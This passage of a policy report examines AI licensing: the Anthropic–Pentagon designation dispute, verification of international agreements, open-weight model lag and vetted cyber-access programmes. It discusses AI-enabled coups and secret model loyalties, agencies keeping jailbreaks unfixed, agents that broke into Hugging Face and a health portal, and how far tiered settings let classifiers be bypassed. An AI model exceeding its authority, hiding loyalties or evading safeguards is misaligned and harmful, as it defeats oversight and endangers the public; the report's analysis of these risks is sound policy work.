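The section 4713 designation remains in force despite Lin's injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. It keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and defence contracts, but other agencies may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic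 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a settlement.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

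Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this principle when it wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If each supplier set its own limits, what the armed forces could do would depend on which company won the contract.

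Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeal judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that had planned around Claude would be in a weak position if Anthropic added a third limit during a war.

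Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to accept that offer, but it gives it no reason to also label the company a security threat, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeal judges. Military opinion is divided too, since a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

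If every supplier agrees to all lawful uses, the law becomes the only limit on how the government uses their AI. That may soon happen beyond the Pentagon. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say the government has proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over all the AI tools it buys. Whether this is safe depends on how well the law restrains a government that interprets it in private.

### When "lawful" is a weak limit

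A secret interpretation of the law can last for years. From 2006, a US surveillance court, meeting in secret, repeatedly allowed the NSA to collect the phone records of huge numbers of Americans under a statute that let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, an AI supplier would have had no grounds to object during those years.

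Laws may also permit things that nobody could do when legislators wrote them. An agency may lawfully hold millions of records about where people went and what they bought, but it could never employ enough analysts to read them all. An AI system could combine them into a profile of each person. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case on surveillance. Changing the law through Congress is a better remedy than a limit in one company's contract, which stops applying when the government changes supplier.

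*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when officials order them to. Human officials can refuse an illegal order, and they risk prosecution if they carry it out. An agent that obeyed every order, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", would remove this check. The proposal answers part of the democratic objection to Anthropic's limits, because legislatures and courts would set the standard instead of the supplier.

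It is much less clear whose reading of the law the agent should follow. If it accepted the opinion of the agency's lawyers, it would have helped with the phone records. If it relied on its own reading, it might refuse a lawful order in combat, which was Katsas's worry. Under military law, soldiers should presume that an order is lawful but must refuse one that is plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An agent could follow the same rule and refer doubtful orders to a lawyer outside the chain of command. This would prevent flagrant crimes, but not a secret programme backed by a careful legal argument.

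Unrestricted AI might also help a leader stay in power illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace them. They identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

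These dangers support both sides of the Pentagon dispute. Removing every restriction at a defence secretary's request makes it easier to build a force that obeys one person. But a model that secretly served its developer would be dangerous too, so the Pentagon is right to look for hidden behaviour in the models it buys. A controlled exception for a single agency could also create the exclusive access that the authors warn about. They recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

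This is a forecast, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Armed forces still need people to fly aircraft, guard buildings and move supplies, and those people can refuse. The argument becomes stronger as AI takes over more of that work. But by then it may be difficult to add restrictions if the people who control the systems oppose them.

### When the tester also wants the model

A security agency may have the best experts to test a dangerous model but also a strong interest in using it. The NSA's director decides which models Trump's executive order covers, and the agency breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence. It had reportedly begun using the first Mythos model by April.

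The NSA could be tempted to set the threshold so that it gets early access to the models it wants. If its testers found a jailbreak, its spies might prefer that the developer didn't fix it. There is no public evidence that the agency has acted this way, but the test is classified, so outsiders probably wouldn't find out if it had.

Governments already face a similar conflict over ordinary software flaws. Under a 2017 White House policy, US officials from several departments decide together whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it secret for espionage. The NSA provides the secretariat, but departments with other interests, including Commerce, also take part. A licensing law could divide the work in the same way, with the NSA running the tests while a civilian body sets the pass mark and decides who may have the model. All of these officials would still work for the president, who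 could overrule them to get the model.

In the supply chain dispute, a single official had the same conflict. Michael negotiated the contract with Amodei and then wrote the memo that described Anthropic as a hostile party. The department's regulations call for a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, to assess the risk before any designation. The government conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. An official who had not spent three months in the negotiations might have asked Anthropic whether it could really switch Claude off.

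### Checks within the government

Armed forces already review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but it carries out similar legal reviews as a matter of policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Of these checks, this approval is the closest to a licence in its timing, and the reviewers can see classified information.

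But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve development under the 2023 directive. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. A weapons review may also miss a general-purpose model that sorts intelligence or searches phone records, because it is not clearly a weapon.

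**Inspectors general**, who investigate their own departments, can examine how staff used a system. They have security clearances and some legal independence, but the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds and must then notify Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. An inspector who fears dismissal may avoid the cases where the president has most at stake.

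**Reports to legislators** work only if they contain useful information. Before excluding a company under section 3252, the defence secretary must explain the risk to congressional committees and decide that no milder measure would be enough. Hegseth sent letters to the committees, but Lin found that they did not describe what milder measures the department had considered. Committees can respond to an inadequate report by holding hearings or withholding money. The incoming Democratic majorities will have more reason to do this than the Republicans who received Hegseth's letters.

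**Courts** can give orders that a department must obey, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic well before her final ruling. Anthropic could sue because it knew about the ban and was losing money. People whom an agency watches in secret have a much harder time suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing because they could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Court review therefore protects an AI company better than it protects the people on whom the military uses its product.

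A legislature could instead require an agency to get a court's approval before using an unrestricted model for domestic surveillance. This approval would work as a licence issued from outside the executive branch. One risk is that the court would hear only from the government, as the US surveillance court did when it repeatedly approved the phone records programme. In 2015, Congress allowed that court to appoint independent lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A court that approved uses of AI would also need such lawyers, as well as its own technical experts.

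### Licensing the supplier

A civil law has the most control over a military model just before delivery, because the developer still has the model and, as a private company, must obey the law whoever the customer is. Once the model is running on military computers, the developer cannot change it, and a civilian inspector may not be able to enter the building.

A licence to supply the armed forces could require an independent test for hidden behaviour, which would also serve the Pentagon's interests. The licence could also require the Pentagon to name an official responsible for each reduced-safeguard version, and require the system to keep records that inspectors general and courts can read. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see those scores, and a law could give them to someone outside the chain of command without telling the company anything about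 military operations.

Drafters would have to adapt rules written for commercial products. If the AI Kill Switch Act applied to Claude Gov, for example, Anthropic would have to build in the kind of remote control that Michael wrongly believed it already had. For a military system, someone other than the developer would have to control the switch, such as an officer supervised by a civilian inspector.

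A government that disliked the conditions could train its own model or alter an open-weight one, and a supplier's licence would have no effect. It could also use a war to justify ignoring the conditions. A law with no emergency exception would probably be ignored in wartime, so Congress might let the defence secretary waive a condition for a fixed period, such as 30 days, after giving written reasons to the congressional committees. The waiver would have to end automatically unless Congress renewed it, because courts might not end it during a war. The judges who heard Anthropic's emergency motion in April were unwilling to override the Pentagon while fighting continued.

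## Can licensing work when foreign states and open models lie outside it?

A national licence binds only the people and companies that a country's courts can reach. A foreign state can still build a dangerous model, a developer abroad can publish one with open weights, and someone can steal or copy a licensed model.

### What a national licence can do about each gap

No US law can make the Chinese government ask permission before it trains a model, but the United States can restrict what such a project buys, mainly chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the new controls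 target Chinese organisations that rent computing power abroad without buying the restricted chips. Such rules also give China a reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is still allowed to buy because it was building its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind.

A country can also require a licence from any foreign company that sells to its residents. Similarly, the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply, but this incentive doesn't apply to a foreign army, which has no customers.

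When a developer abroad publishes an open-weight model, a licensing authority could bar domestic websites from hosting the files and cloud companies from running them. It could also require hospitals, banks and other businesses to use only licensed models, which would reduce the risk of an unlicensed agent exceeding its authority in those organizations. But a criminal could still download a copy from a foreign site and run it at home. Lawful users would lose more than criminals, because they value open-weight models for keeping data private and because no developer can withdraw a copy they already have.

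The authority could stop its own country's developers from publishing weights, but this would not remove the best open-weight models from circulation. The two that AISI chose to test this summer as likely leaders, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese.

Licensing helps most against theft, because the weights start out with a company that has to obey the law. The authority could limit how many employees can access the weights, cap how much data can leave the machines that hold them, and require the company to report a theft immediately so that defenders have some warning. It could also require developers to check who their customers are and look for attempts to copy the model by distillation. Withdrawing the developer's licence after a theft would not stop the thief from using the weights.

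### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier analysis put the average lag at three months.

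Cyber ability matters more for licensing, and AISI measured it separately in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The study also used a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the network as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

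These lags of four to seven months are shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, and the open-weight models were cheaper to run than the Claude models. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Later, in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a less alarming estimate of the lag in cyber ability, six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the gap could be overstated, because testers often run open-weight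 models through outside companies that may degrade their performance.

### What a twelve-month restriction would gain

Suppose the government restricts a new model to approved users for R months, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears after L months. The restriction keeps those abilities from everyone else for whichever period is shorter, or min(R, L). For a restriction of twelve months, the estimates give these results:

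| Estimate of the lag | Months of effective restriction | Months after an equivalent is public |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall ability: 4 months | 4 | 8 |
| AISI, cyber ability: 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability: 6 to 7 months | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
| Epoch AI's overall lag, almost doubled to correct for public benchmarks | Nearly 8 | Just over 4 |

During the months in the last column, both criminals and law-abiding users could use the open-weight equivalent. Continuing the restriction would therefore mainly hurt the developer, which would lose customers to a free rival.

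The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The lag is the same for the dangerous ability as for the average.** AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A joint test by AISI and CAISI suggests that this may take longer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set a new best for open-weight models but was far behind the leading US models at turning flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
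- **Restricting the leading model does not slow its followers.** If they learn partly by distillation, they cannot copy a model they cannot use, and the lag would grow.
- **Somebody keeps publishing.** Chinese companies could decide to keep their best models closed, or their government could tell them to.
- **Equal scores mean equal danger.** A model that matches another on tests may still help a real attacker less.

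Four months is enough for useful work on software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix, which brings the total to about four months. Defenders with early access would have to find most of the flaws almost immediately to finish within a four-month lag, while a seven-month lag would give them three months to search first. They could start with the software that most other systems depend on. Hospitals and factories that run equipment for decades without updates would still be exposed when the lag ended, though they could use the time to disconnect some of it from the internet.

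The same lag would be much less useful against biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks on customers within a few months, but nobody can vaccinate a population against an unknown virus in that time. AISI also cautions that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities.

### Could inspectors verify an international licence?

If the main AI powers agreed to license their own developers to a common standard, a restriction could last longer than the lag, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Martin and Kelly think outsiders can verify limits on frontier AI, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) is more cautious. It describes six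 largely independent verification methods, which use security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. But it notes that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, and it considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

Chips are a natural place to start because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. An authority could register each chip at the factory and check its location from time to time. The chip would answer a coded message from a computer at a known place, and the delay would set an upper limit on the distance between them. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, since the signal has to travel both ways. The check helps locate a chip but doesn't show what it is doing, and it misses chips that a country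 makes itself or smuggled in before registration began.

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, which can photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Training a frontier model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take roughly 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed (about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each). Finishing in three months would require about 32,000 chips, which would use about 45 megawatts with their servers and cooling. A developer willing to wait two years could use about 4,000 chips and less than 6 megawatts, in a building that would look like any other data centre. Better training methods will further reduce the number of chips needed.

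Inspectors could visit a site and examine what its chips have done. One method is for the developer to save copies of the model during training, along with the data it used. Inspectors then repeat a few randomly chosen stages and check that they get the same results. This would expose a false record, but developers would worry that inspectors might steal the model, so the checks would have to run on sealed machines that both sides trust. Inspections also require that inspectors know the site exists and are allowed in.

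Whistleblowers can reveal what monitoring technology misses, because a large project needs many skilled people, any of whom might report it. But they may speak too late. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. As AI took over more of the work, an AI project would also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

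Three things would be especially hard to find:

| Method | Military sites | Later training on small clusters | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Misses home-made and smuggled chips | Locates registered chips but not their purpose | Misses copies on untracked chips |
| Power use and satellite images | Finds large sites, unless they are underground, but not their purpose | Misses them | Misses them |
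| Inspection | Works only if the state opens the site | Misses undeclared clusters | Finds copies only at inspected sites |
| Whistleblowers | Possible, at great personal risk | Possible, but few people would know | Possible if an insider knows of the theft |

Small clusters matter because removing a model's safeguards or teaching it new skills takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) therefore proposes monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. This would catch much more than a rule for giant data centres, but it would also cover universities and small companies around the world, and it would still miss a copied model running below that threshold. Compliance with an international licence could therefore be verified with some confidence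 for new frontier models, but with very little for models that have already spread.

### Chemical weapons and encryption

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states will sometimes accept inspections, even at military sites. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the entire declared stockpile had been destroyed. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, because many chemicals used to make weapons have ordinary uses too. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gives those countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly restrict outsiders' access to chips.

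Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and still cheated. The convention's own investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Chemical weapons are also easier to verify than AI models. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch workers destroy it, but a state could delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on a few disks.

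US export controls on encryption had no inspectors and depended on keeping software inside the country. For much of the 1990s, US companies could generally export only products with short, 40-bit keys, so Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a message from the weak version in eight days. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had already spread abroad over the internet, and supporters later exported its source code as a printed book and scanned it in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The US government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

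The controls did delay strong encryption in popular products, but they left a lasting weakness. Many websites still supported the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use them.

Controls on frontier AI can work while a developer is training a model, because training takes a large site and scarce equipment. At that stage, a model is more like chemical weapons than encryption software. Controls on encryption had no such stage, because one programmer with an ordinary computer could write the encryption program PGP. Once a model's weights are public, it spreads as encryption software does, so controls would have to take effect before publication.

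### China's own controls

Chinese developers already need something close to a licence to serve the public at home. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Any regulator would have to limit both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals, and China set numerical limits on them well before any US proposal did.

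The dangers on China's list differ from those that concern American supporters of licensing. They include threats to state power and socialist values, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. The measures also exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They therefore provide little assurance about a model whose weights a Chinese company publishes worldwide. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI with attacks without resistance.

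China may now be paying more attention to dangerous abilities. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described the US and Chinese governments as taking more control over the release of frontier models, who can use them and which abilities to restrict. If Beijing decided that open-weight models threatened its own security, it could stop Chinese companies from publishing them far more easily than Washington could. Such a ban would do more than any US licence to close the gap that open-weight models leave in licensing.

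### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China described it as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Beijing still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, its spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.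 through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Two possible topics for the US-China talks are closely related to licensing: uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons abilities to non-state groups. Bessent named both, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri took up this point two weeks later in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on those duties, each could enforce them on its own companies without a treaty.

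Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has said which decisions it covers or how anyone would monitor compliance. China's own account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported.

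China and the United States had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have published any results.

Even the incident channel needs domestic rules to work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which to share. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule would impose that requirement on American companies. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than the September agreement, because China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up. The dialogue has so far given neither country a right to inspect the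 other's laboratories.

### The argument from competition

Opponents of a unilateral licence say it would slow only the country that adopted it. The United States has an overall lead of about four months. If a licensing review delayed every US release by three months, foreign customers would get American products only one month ahead of the best open-weight ones. US developers would earn less to spend on their next models, and some users would move to systems with weaker safeguards. The lead also has military value, since the US armed forces rely on the same companies. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so the United States is less likely to seek a common licence that would remove the disadvantage.

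How much of its lead a country gives up through licensing depends on which activity needs the licence. Requiring a licence for release delays sales, but the developer can continue training, and the government and approved defenders can use the model in the meantime. A licence for training could slow progress at the frontier and would give up more of the lead. Chinese companies face delays too, since they must pass their own government's assessment before serving the public at home.

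The case for the US acting alone is that the greatest dangers currently appear first within its jurisdiction. AISI has consistently found that the most capable cyber models are closed, and the ones that made the April jump were American. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reported. A US licence could have covered the developer in both cases, even though China was building its own models.

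Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different conditions in a licence. Security against theft costs a developer some money and makes work less convenient, but it protects the national lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up immediately. Tests for agents that exceed their authority also protect the developer's own country first. A long ban on public release is much harder for a country acting alone to justify, since a foreign open-weight model may make it pointless within months. A licensing authority could review each restriction whenever an open-weight model matched the restricted model's score on its tests of dangerous ability. It might then lift a cyber restriction after five months but keep one on biological weapons, where open-weight models might still be well behind and each month of delay could matter more.

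## Do controlled exceptions weaken protection for ordinary users?

Each exemption from a restriction on a model gives one more organisation a dangerous tool that could be stolen or misused to harm the public. But the public benefits if the organisation uses the tool to repair software that everyone runs. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends largely on where the model runs and how well the organisation isolates it.

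### Who gets an exception

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen itself: 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it invited about 150 more from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these new organisations could affect more than 100 million people.

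On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
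| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main security requirements | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

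Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work, and Red Team applicants also need evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants together with the US government. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to their own security controls. Its software enforces some of these, such as the expiry of access keys, but only an outside inspection could confirm that a company runs background checks.

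Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks. They need no new approval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). New applicants to that tier must show they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. About 200 organisations may therefore hold the least restricted version because they met an older, broader test.

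Anthropic requires members to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default storage period for Mythos models as 30 days. But organisations already exempt from storage can stay exempt, which leaves less evidence to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's guide describes no appeal for a member that loses access.

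OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, a month or two after Glasswing. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that the Blue tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, while the Red tier offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier research. OpenAI reviews each request based on the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Individuals must be at least 18 and set up extra account security.

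Approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, can also build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This extends the benefit to customers who would never apply for access themselves, but it also makes the seller responsible for part of the checking. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a member's customers prompt the model.

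### Repairs to software that everyone uses

Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Maintainers have fixed both, so anyone who installs the new versions benefits, even without access to the model.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the data comes from 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in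 different ways. The partners that reported may also have been the most active, so the fivefold estimate is uncertain.

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Partners and maintainers had released just over 9,300 patches by October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7% of the number of flaws found, although one patch can fix several.

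Anthropic's public record of its own open-source work is better evidence. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance, so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the details. Openwall (2026), a software security site, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
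| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but 4,458 reported flaws still had no known patch in November. Some of those reports may be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company has removed duplicates that inflated its earlier totals.

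Outside data also supports this. Epoch AI found that 21 major software companies and projects publicly reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise.

These figures don't measure attacks prevented, and some of the flaws would have been found anyway, since Anthropic's public models can also look for flaws in a user's own code. The exceptions have led to repairs in widely used software, but holders find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. When announcing its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic said that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). Helping maintainers with the backlog will do more good than adding more holders.

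### How likely is a leak?

Access can leak through a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a customer with undisclosed ties. In the main reported case, US officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The public evidence is weak because it comes from unnamed sources, but the case shows why a licensing authority would need to check who controls a company as well as how it protects its passwords.

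The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a given year. The chance that none of n holders leaks is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one leak, at 1% each | Chance of at least one leak, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
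| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10% with 200 holders, each holder's yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1,900. Nobody knows the real rate. Leaks are also not independent, because many holders use the same cloud companies and login software, so one failure could expose dozens of them together. The risk also depends on how many people have access. If 200 organisations each gave access to the maximum of 25 users, 5,000 people could leak it.

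When many people hold licenses, a regulator should assume that some access will leak and consider how long each leak would last. If each of 200 holders had a 1% chance of a leak each year, there would be two leaks a year on average. If the developer took 30 days to detect each one, intruders would have 60 days of access a year. Detecting each leak within one day would reduce that to two days. Faster detection could therefore reduce the harm as much as stricter selection of license holders.

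This works only while the developer hosts the model. The developer can then close the holder's account, and its records may show what the intruder asked for. It can't take back answers the intruder has already received.

If a thief copies the weights instead, closing the original account does not affect the copy. The same problem arises when a developer installs a model on a customer's own computers, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

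A holder can also leak its findings. An attacker who stole a company's list of unrepaired flaws could use it without access to the model. The repair backlog is therefore a security risk in itself, and an authority that checked only access to the model would miss it.

### What public users give up

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cyber work. Anthropic measured the effect by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber challenges. With the public safeguards on, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team settings, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. That is about the same success rate as with no safeguards, so a leaked Red Team account could be nearly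 as useful to an attacker as a Specialized one.

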